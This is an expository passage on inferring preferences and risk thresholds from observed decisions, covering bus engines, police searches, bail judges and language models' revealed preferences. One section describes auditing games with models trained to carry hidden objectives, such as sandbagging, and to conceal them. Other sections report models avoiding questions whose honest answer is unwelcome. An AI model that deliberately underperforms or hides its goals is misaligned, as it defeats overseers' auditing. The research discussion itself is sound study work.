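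This is encouraging, but the observer's model improved only because the experimenters mixed in more and more of the right answer. The experiment does not show how an observer could find a better model without being given that answer. It also treated ten people as one average player, and the demonstrations the observer saw came from the imitation.

Hong and colleagues also prove a bound that fits these results:

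expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model

The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Halving this error halves the bound. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions depends on the reward. If different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, c is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

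The bound requires, roughly, that once raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that without this condition, a model can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error. Their example is contrived, because the demonstrator departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

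These findings seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slight error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, but the two results assume different things about what the observer already knows. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, including ones with very large potentials. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, and the bound assumes that behaviour is enough to identify the true reward. A roughly correct behavioural model may therefore be good enough for finding a landing pad, but this is weak evidence that it would be enough when the observer doesn't know what kind of goal to look for.

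### Language models with planted objectives

Researchers can also train a language model to pursue a chosen objective, then challenge auditors who don't know the objective to discover it. This is called an auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could.

The task can be harder than inferring where a dot is going, because the trainers can also teach the model to hide its objective. If the objective shows in one answer in a hundred, auditors who ask 200 unrelated questions have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, though they still have to recognise it. If the model answers everything the auditors ask as an ordinary model would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and more questions of the same kind won't help.

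Auditors who can inspect the training data have evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Documents that reward an odd habit are a clue even if the model never shows the habit in conversation. Access to the model's internal workings might help in the same way as reading Alice's decision procedure in the poker example, if the auditors can tell what the parts represent.

Planting the objective lets the experimenters score the auditors' answers against it, but it may also make the task unrealistic. The auditors know that there is probably something to find, and the trainers can usually describe the objective in a sentence. An objective that arose by accident might be vaguer and might not be mentioned anywhere in the training data.

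## Thresholds read from the records of human decision makers

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true threshold, so an inferred one is only as reliable as the data and assumptions behind it. Economists and statisticians have tried to infer thresholds from large sets of records of engine replacements, police searches, medical diagnoses and bail decisions.

### One manager's bus engines

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Older engines were more likely to break down, which cost money and annoyed passengers, but a replacement cost $7,500 to $9,500 at 1985 prices. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used Zurcher's decisions to infer how he weighed the risk of breakdowns against the price of replacement.

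Rust had monthly records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 and used the records for the 104 newest. These records contain 8,156 monthly decisions, only 60 of which were replacements.

Among the buses bought in 1975, Zurcher replaced one engine at 121,300 miles, while another was still in use at 352,450. He therefore wasn't following the simplest model, in which he looks only at the mileage since the last replacement and replaces every engine that passes a fixed cut-off. A fixed cut-off would also have revealed little about his reasons, because an observer can estimate at most one feature of the costs from one number.

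Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also responded to things missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a lack of free service bays. If these hidden influences follow the extreme value distribution, the noisy-choice formula gives the probability that he replaces an engine with mileage x:

P(replace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

d = c(x) − c(0) − RC + γ × (expected future value with a new engine − expected future value with the old one)

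Here c(x) is the monthly running cost at mileage x, including whatever value Zurcher put on passengers' goodwill, RC is the cost of a replacement, and γ is the discount factor. In the model, the probability of replacement rises gradually with mileage instead of jumping at a sharp cut-off.

As in maximum-entropy IRL, a computer then searches for the costs whose best replacement policy makes Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

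The decisions determine the costs only relative to the size of the hidden influences. Rust used the known price of a replacement to convert the costs to dollars. For the buses bought from 1979 onwards, the average replacement price of $9,499 corresponded to an estimate of 11.7 units, so one unit was about $810. Zurcher had acted as if each of these buses cost $3.75 more a month to run for every 5,000 miles on its engine, so a bus with 300,000 miles would cost $225 a month more than one with a new engine. For the 1975 buses, the increase was only $1.70 per 5,000 miles.

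These figures may explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. In the model, he expected the newer buses' running costs to rise more than twice as fast. Rust had no data on running costs or breakdowns, so he could not check whether Zurcher was right, or tell how much of the estimated running costs reflected repair bills and how much reflected concern for passengers.

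### Why Rust had to assume a discount factor

A manager who ignored the future would replace an engine only when the saving in this month's running costs exceeded the price of a replacement. Rust compared this short-sighted model (γ = 0) with a far-sighted one (γ = 0.9999), and the far-sighted model fitted better. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, an improvement in fit this large would have occurred with a probability of about 3% for the newer buses and 5% for the 1975 buses. Another of Rust's tests showed that the two sets of buses differ too much to be pooled, although pooling all 104 makes the result look much stronger.

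Rust could not estimate γ precisely. Replacing 0.9999 with 0.98 or 0.999999 barely changed the fit, because a lower discount factor postpones replacements much as a higher replacement cost does. Even the evidence against a γ of 0 depended on assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust allowed a cubic curve, a γ of 0.9999 fit only slightly better than 0, and when he allowed a curve of any shape, it fit no better.

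So the discount factor had to come from outside knowledge. Rust argued that it must be large because the short-sighted model, with a γ of 0, implies that running costs rise implausibly fast. With the same conversion to dollars, monthly running costs in that model rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. This seems a good reason to reject a γ of 0, but it does not help to choose between 0.98 and 0.9999.

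The two models predict the same number of replacements at the price the company paid. At lower prices the short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the far-sighted one, and at higher prices it predicts fewer. As with the Danish car tax, replacement costs had varied too little for past behaviour alone to show which prediction was right.

Few engines in the records had passed 300,000 miles, and cost curves that fitted about equally well implied very different behaviour beyond that point. Rust could also ask Zurcher directly, and he chose the curves on which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. He explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. His answer is useful evidence, although it concerns a situation he had seldom faced.

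The model assumes that, once the mileage is known, the hidden influences in one month don't help predict those in the next. Rust tested this assumption and found strong evidence against it for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 ones. This would make sense if some engines were persistently worse than others. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how Rust and later researchers had processed the data. The corrections changed the estimates only modestly and left the results of the tests for short-sightedness essentially the same.

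### Police searches in North Carolina

Rust studied one decision maker and saw no breakdowns. Police records cover many decision makers and also show whether each search succeeded. Simoiu and colleagues obtained records of 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. They excluded the state patrol, which made nearly half the stops but only 12% of the searches, and kept the 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments. Officers searched in 4.1% of these stops, or about 184,000 times, and found contraband in 29% of the searches.

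Their threshold test assumes that every stop follows three steps:

1. The officer estimates the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. The signal distribution describes how p varies among the stopped drivers of one racial group in one department.
2. The officer searches if p is at least as high as the department's threshold for that group.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p, which means that officers' estimates are right on average.

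The search rate is then the share of the signal distribution above the threshold, and the success rate is the average of p within that share. These two rates alone do not determine the threshold, as the example of the red and blue drivers showed.

Simoiu and colleagues therefore build each signal distribution from a group effect and a department effect. If the odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times as high for one group as for another in Raleigh, the model assumes they are 1.5 times as high in every other department. The spread follows a similar rule. For 100 departments and four groups, 206 numbers describe all the distributions. Given these numbers, each search rate determines a threshold, which leaves 400 success rates from which to estimate the 206 numbers. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the statewide average.

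The table shows the records and the inferred thresholds, averaged over departments. The last column gives the range that contains the threshold with 95% probability under the model.

| Drivers | Stops | Searched | Searches that find contraband | Inferred threshold | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
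| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Officers seem to search black and Hispanic drivers on less than half the suspicion they require for white drivers. If these thresholds reflect how officers weigh the two possible errors, officers consider missing contraband about 6 times as bad as a needless search when the driver is white, and about 13 times as bad when the driver is black.

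Simpler tests give less consistent results. In 57 departments, officers searched black drivers more often than white drivers but found contraband less often when they did, and both comparisons suggest discrimination against black drivers. In 42 departments, including Raleigh's, the two comparisons pointed in opposite directions. Raleigh officers searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, but found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The rates of finding contraband, taken alone, would suggest bias against white drivers.

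The threshold test gives the opposite answer for Raleigh, with a threshold of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. By its estimates, searches of black drivers succeeded more often because of infra-marginality: more black drivers had a likelihood of carrying contraband far above the threshold. Other evidence supports this explanation. Searches made because an officer saw suspected contraband succeed 52% of the time, and stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to such a search.

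### How far the search thresholds can be trusted

The fitted model reproduces the search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the success rates to within about 3 points. The match on search rates is weak evidence for the model, because each group in each department has its own threshold, which can be adjusted to fit its search rate. The match on success rates is a better test.

Simoiu and colleagues also checked several ways in which the result could be wrong:

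- Officers in one department may not share a threshold. In simulated data where the threshold varied from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points, the gap between the groups remained.
- Officers may search more readily at some times, or search some kinds of driver more readily. When the researchers analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender, the thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers were lower than those for white drivers in every case.
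- The method may find differences where there are none. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the thresholds came out nearly equal.

Another check counted only searches based on probable cause, because the law requires less suspicion for some other searches, such as those that follow an arrest. It also left out searches that a driver's probation status may have triggered. The thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. Higher thresholds were expected, since officers should need more suspicion for these searches. But the threshold for white drivers had been 15%, while the threshold for black drivers barely changed. The evidence that black and Hispanic drivers face lower thresholds is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

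A lower threshold may also have a cause other than prejudice. Officers might search more readily when they suspect a more serious offence, and the records do not include what they suspected. Searches might also take less time in heavily policed neighbourhoods. In either case, the thresholds could differ between groups even if officers paid no attention to race.

### Radiologists who differ in skill

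Decision makers with the same threshold may act differently because some of them read the evidence better. Suppose 12% of the patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. Two radiologists both think that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so each has a threshold of 10%. The first reads X-rays perfectly and diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of patients. The second cannot read them at all, puts the risk at 12% for everyone, and diagnoses every patient. An observer who judged them by their diagnosis rates would wrongly conclude that the second is far more afraid of missing a case.

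Researchers had often treated differences in how often decision makers choose an option as differences in preference. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tested this assumption in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using chest X-rays of American veterans. The X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so the radiologists had comparable patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds.

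For example, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 120 have pneumonia. One diagnoses 150 patients and misses 20 cases, while the other diagnoses 200 and misses 30. The first made 50 false alarms and the second 110, so the second made more errors of both kinds. A different threshold alone could not cause this, because it would reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. The second radiologist must be less skilled, whether or not the two have the same preferences.

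Less skilled radiologists also have a reason to diagnose more often. They are in doubt more often, and diagnosing when in doubt makes sense if missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. An observer who ignores skill will mistake some of this reasonable caution for an unusual dislike of missed cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated skill and preference together and concluded that differences in skill account for part of the variation in diagnoses.

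### Bail judges whose decisions fit no threshold

To separate skill from preference, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu had to assume a statistical form for what radiologists learn from an X-ray. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, makes no such assumption about what a decision maker privately knows. He tests whether any threshold could explain the decisions, rather than estimating one.

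He applies the test to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A released defendant may fail to appear in court. Suppose a judge has accurate beliefs about this risk and releases everyone below some threshold. Then in any group of defendants, the average risk of those the judge releases is at most the threshold, and the average risk of those the judge detains is at least the threshold. So for every pair of groups to which the judge applies the same threshold,

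failure rate of those released in one group ≤ highest possible failure rate of those detained in the other

If this condition fails for any pair, no threshold fits the judge's decisions, whatever the judge learned about the defendants in court.

The records contain the left side but not the right, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But New York assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so an observer can use other judges' decisions to put limits on the right side. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with clean records, and 6% of those released fail to appear. A lenient judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and 10% of those released fail to appear.

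- Of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 90, and 9 of them fail to appear. The other 10 might all have failed to appear or all have come to court, so between 9 and 19 of the 100 would fail if released.
- The strict judge's defendants are similar, so between 9 and 19 of every 100 would fail there too. The 60 whom the strict judge releases account for 3.6 of these failures.
- The 40 whom the strict judge detains must account for the remaining 5.4 to 15.4, which is a failure rate of 13.5% to 38.5%.

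Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed several earlier court dates, and 45% of these fail to appear. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 45% to explain these releases and at most 38.5% to explain the detentions of people with clean records. The judge could reduce failures to appear, while keeping the same number of people in jail, by releasing more defendants with clean records and fewer who have missed several court dates.

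Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges from 2008 to 2013 failed tests of this kind. The true share may be higher, because a judge who passes may still be making mistakes that are consistent with some unusual threshold. The judges erred on defendants whose recorded characteristics made them especially low or high risks, by responding too little to the difference between them.

The result depends on which characteristics the analysis allows to affect a judge's threshold. Rambachan allows thresholds to differ by race, for example, but assumes that a defendant's record of missed court dates affects only the judge's estimate of the risk. If a judge deliberately gave people with bad records another chance, the test would wrongly count this as a mistake about risk. Rambachan therefore repeats the analysis with several lists of characteristics.

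Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test with an algorithm. When the algorithm took over only their decisions about the highest- and lowest-risk defendants, a combined score for missed court dates and detentions improved by up to 20% in the worst case that the data allow, and never got worse. When it took over all their decisions, the score could fall by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to each kind of harm. The judges' decisions about the other defendants may therefore contain useful private information.

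### When the record shows the outcome of only one choice

Each observer had to make up for something missing from the records.

| Decisions | What the records omit | What the observer used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Engine replacements | Running costs and breakdowns | The price of an engine, and assumptions about the cost curve and discount factor |
| Police searches | Contraband in cars that officers did not search | An assumed form for the distribution of risk, shared across departments |
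| Bail | What detained defendants would have done | Other judges' decisions about similar defendants |

Without information about the missing outcomes, the outcomes of one choice limit the threshold on only one side. The strict judge's threshold for defendants with clean records must be at least 6%, because 6% of those released failed to appear. The comparison with the lenient judge shows that it is at most 38.5%. Without that comparison, we could not rule out that every detained defendant would have fled and that the strict judge knew this, so the threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Rambachan proves that when nothing limits what the missing outcomes could be, every pattern of decisions is compatible with accurate beliefs and some threshold.

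Seeing more outcomes does not help if every characteristic may affect the judge's threshold. The judge could then have one threshold for people with clean records and another for people who have missed court dates, and the decisions about the two groups would no longer contradict each other. A test remains possible only if, within a group, the people detained were clearly less risky than the people released.

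The lenient judge's record is informative only because the court gives both judges similar defendants and the judges don't release the same people. If the court sent the most difficult cases to the strict judge, more of the detained defendants might have failed to appear than the calculation allows. The judges may still differ in their preferences and private information. An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm's decisions with the pooled decisions of all New York judges. Rambachan points out that drawing conclusions about mistakes from this comparison requires judges to share both preferences and private information.

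The observer also needs many similar cases. Suppose the strict judge had released only ten people with clean records and all ten had come to court. The probability of this would be 54% if the true failure rate were 6%, and still 11% if it were 20%. Estimating the rates in the example would take hundreds of releases.

A rocket operator with no competitors may provide none of these advantages. No other operator launches similar rockets, and if this one cancels a launch and dismantles the rocket, nobody finds out whether the rocket would have failed.

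## What language models' choices reveal

Researchers can give a language model much the same choice a thousand times, which they can't do with an operator facing a rocket, because the model starts each conversation without any memory of the last. But nobody knows the true objective of a model trained in the ordinary way, so researchers can only check a fitted objective against more of the model's behaviour. Studies from 2026 suggest that recent models choose consistently enough for a utility function to predict their answers to similar questions, but the results are much more mixed on whether the function predicts anything else.

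### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

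They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve every time the model considers it. If the curves for outcomes x and y have means μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The formula is a close relative of noisily rational choice, but it uses bell curves instead of the Gumbel distribution and gives each outcome its own amount of noise.

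The main test was whether the fitted utilities could predict answers about pairs left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles like the one among tea, coffee and cocoa. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

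*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in 20 models, the most capable of which were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The evidence was weaker for choices between work tasks. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and without them the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

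Coherence is weak evidence of where a ranking comes from. Any rule that gives each outcome a fixed score produces choices without cycles. A model that ranked outcomes by how warmly its training texts describe them would pass these tests, even if the ranking had no influence on anything else it did. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could predict the fitted utilities of larger models from the models' internal activity. This suggests that the ranking has some internal basis, but a score for warmth might have one too.

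### Exchange rates between lives

The most disturbing results concern trade-offs between people. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N of its members:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of their sizes at which their curves give the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

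The logarithm makes such ratios hard to interpret. If two curves have the same slope a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a). A difference of 0.46 gives a rate of 1.6 if the slope is 1, but a rate of 10 if the slope is 0.2. A rate of 10 may therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on a model's choices, or that the number of lives has a small one.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. The original questions described people being saved in each option, but not what would happen to the group the model did not choose. When a critic reran the experiment with the released code and added to the questions that the other group would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to about 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match,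 and that the rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means the original figures describe answers given without reasoning first, to one form of question.

Another criticism is that some models answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000 in both orders, but when the choice was between $3,000 and the car, it answered "A" both times. Averaging over the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 preference and made the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers.

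That explanation works well for the car, but less well for nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) let GPT-4o rate its preference on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o valued lives in all the countries equally. When the experimenters removed the midpoint, the ranking of countries returned. Indifference alone would not produce a ranking once the answers are averaged over both orders of the options. GPT-4o may lean slightly towards some countries but follow a rule that all lives count equally whenever the question allows it, in which case the forced choice would measure only the leaning.

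*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a smaller effect in tests of social bias, where offering a neutral option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

Evidence on translation is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages and found that the resulting utilities were strongly correlated. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas in Korean and English, and the probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 on average between the two languages. Both results can be true because very different outcomes, such as an asteroid impact and a free kayak, should rank in the same order in any language, which can keep the correlation high even if close decisions change.

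### Budget choices

Other researchers have given language models the budget tests that economists use on shoppers. In 2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* tested GPT-3.5 on sets of 25 decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food, and ran a parallel experiment with 347 people. *Revealed Rationality* reports that the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

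However, each budget covered only two goods, and a program that always split its spending equally would have scored a perfect 1. The score also depends on the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such tests can help diagnose a trained system but are not evidence that it has a stable utility function. This seems right, since a utility function that changes with the assigned role reflects the role as much as the model.

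In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, so they don't have to estimate them by asking the same question many times. They first check how much probability falls on the options offered, and whether two labels for the same option receive equal probability. If a model gives 70% to "A" and 30% to "B" when both stand for the same thing, its answers to other questions will partly reflect a bias toward the letter A. According to Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested was risk-averse, but to very different degrees.

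### What models say and what they do

A model that answers "A" to a question about kayaks does not have to act on its answer. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tried to get closer to behaviour by comparing the principles models endorse in general with their choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that both questions are hypothetical, so the second does not reveal a preference through action either.

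The gap between models' stated preferences and their choices also depends on which answers they are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could be neutral about general principles, the preferences they did state matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. But when they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered that it depends or that they had no preference, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

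Wang and colleagues made each model perform the task it chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the amount of text was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models.

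In another experiment, models chose between questions to answer, and tended to avoid those whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. When free to write anything, the models had mostly written contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention, and they strongly preferred questions designed to produce that kind of text.

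Wang and colleagues call this last preference "leisure-seeking", but it can be described more simply as a tendency for models to favour the same subjects whether they are writing freely or choosing a question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences like these may be due to other features of the tasks that correlate with their labels. The results are still better evidence about behaviour than hypothetical choices, because an observer could use them to predict which tasks a model will pick when it has to do the ones it chooses.

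Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and let them diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models for the probability of disease. They then used the noisy-choice formula to estimate the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

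Suppose a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral is 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A model that minimised expected loss would diagnose the disease when its probability was above 70%, rule it out below 7.5%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what losses they would assign to these outcomes. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the ones that each set of losses implied.

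| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' own accounts described their decisions poorly, and usually exaggerated how much worse a missed disease was than a false alarm. But the comparison favored the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues had chosen them to match the decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero explains this, but such decisions reveal very little about how a model weighs missed diseases against false alarms.

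The method depends on the stated probabilities being close to the ones the model acts on. Adding random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But if a model consistently overstated or understated the risk, the observer could still misjudge its costs.

### Rewards behind a model's writing

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to the text that models produce. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) used it to try to reconstruct a model's training goals. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the Bayesian version on a model trained to avoid toxic language. As they added evidence in rounds, the range of plausible reward functions narrowed. The remaining uncertainty helped them identify unfamiliar prompts on which an observer should not trust the inferred reward, and exposed cases in which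 that reward relied on a spurious shortcut.

Bou and colleagues checked the inferred reward by training a model with it. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real training reward, which is good evidence that the inferred reward captured what mattered for reducing toxicity. The method also worked for a model trained to be helpful. In both cases, though, the researchers knew what the training was for. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have no real reward to compare with.

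The check also can't show that the inferred reward is the only one that fits. If each reply is a single choice with nothing after it, the formula for a noisy agent's reward becomes

r(prompt, reply) = log π(reply | prompt) + v(prompt)

where v can be any number for each prompt. The replies can reveal which of two answers to a prompt the model favours, but not which prompt it would rather receive. Experiments that let a model choose its own questions supply some of this missing information. A further difficulty is that log π is high for common phrases, which a model may produce because they are frequent in ordinary text and not because its trainers rewarded them.

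### Whether there is a goal to find

All these methods fit an objective without first establishing that the model pursues one. A good fit doesn't prove that it does, because any behaviour fits some reward function. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest asking whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. A robot that always heads for room 3 does well if the only reward is there, while one that wanders at random would probably need a more complicated reward function to make its path look optimal. Xu and Rivera tested the idea only in toy environments, and an agent with a complicated goal might score badly.

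*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its relevant abilities to pursue a known goal. This separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill. Suppose a model can measure and stack blocks accurately when each is a separate task. If it measures only two blocks and guesses the heights of the others when told to build the tallest possible tower, it is failing to use an ability it has. A model that can't measure blocks may build an equally short tower while fully using the abilities it has.

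This approach can't identify a hidden goal. A low score might mean that the model gives up easily or that it is using its abilities for something else. A high score shows only that the model pursues the goal it was given, at least in that setting.

### Predictions outside the original questions

A utility function that describes a model's goals should predict its behaviour in situations not used to fit the function. Yamin and colleagues tested this by changing their medical prompts. When they told models which costs to use, the fitted costs predicted fairly well how much the decisions would improve, with a correlation of 0.56. When they instead gave models accurate probabilities of disease, the correlation was −0.26. This change should have affected only the models' probability estimates, but the models also became less willing to defer, so the costs fitted to their earlier decisions no longer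 applied.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and used them to correctly predict 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

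| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51% |
| An explicit plea for effort, or none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 41% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference for any model on any task. The other results rule out the simplest explanations, because the models could write better when urged to, the judges could tell, and the models took the sponsor's plans into account, writing worse for harmful causes. They may not have believed that a preferred cause would receive the money, but this would not explain why harmful causes had an effect. The ranking therefore predicted the models' answers to similar questions but not their effort.

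Preferences can still affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference may affect whether a model continues or refuses without changing the quality of its writing.

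*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared predictions from questionnaires with predictions from games. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) took 15 tests, some standard and some newly designed, of how they valued their own payoff, another player's payoff, equality and the environment. The models then played three games with the same things at stake. Players contribute to a common good in the first game, must contribute enough to avert a shared loss in the second, and draw on a shared resource in the third.

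All three models gave their own and the other player's payoff about equal weight in the tests, but gave the other player's payoff almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted.

Abels and colleagues gave language models instructions describing 23 different sets of priorities, then used the models' choices in one game to estimate both their priorities and their habits of choice, such as repeating the last move or planning only one step ahead. Without further fitting, these estimates usually predicted choices in a new game at least as accurately as assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly.

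The fitted priorities still varied between games. When models were told to care only about the environment, its average fitted weight was 0.99 in the game about a shared loss but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Priorities fitted to the shared-loss game best predicted choices in the other two. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because contributing in that game costs the player immediately, as in the first game, but can also prevent a loss for everyone, as in the third.

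## What AI developers say about acceptable risk

Companies that build language models publish policies on how they will make risky decisions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the companies could define these thresholds by what a model can do or by how much risk it poses. Most of those that set thresholds based them on what a model can do. Their policies therefore show when a developer plans to add safeguards, but not how much risk it would accept once they are in place.

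### Capabilities, safeguards and risk

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard standard describes how strong those safeguards must be. A risk tolerance is a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The table shows what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains on new biological and chemical weapons.

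| Kind of statement | What Anthropic states |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | With the model, a well-funded team could do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Safeguard standard | Protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with basic technical training |
| Risk tolerance | No probability |

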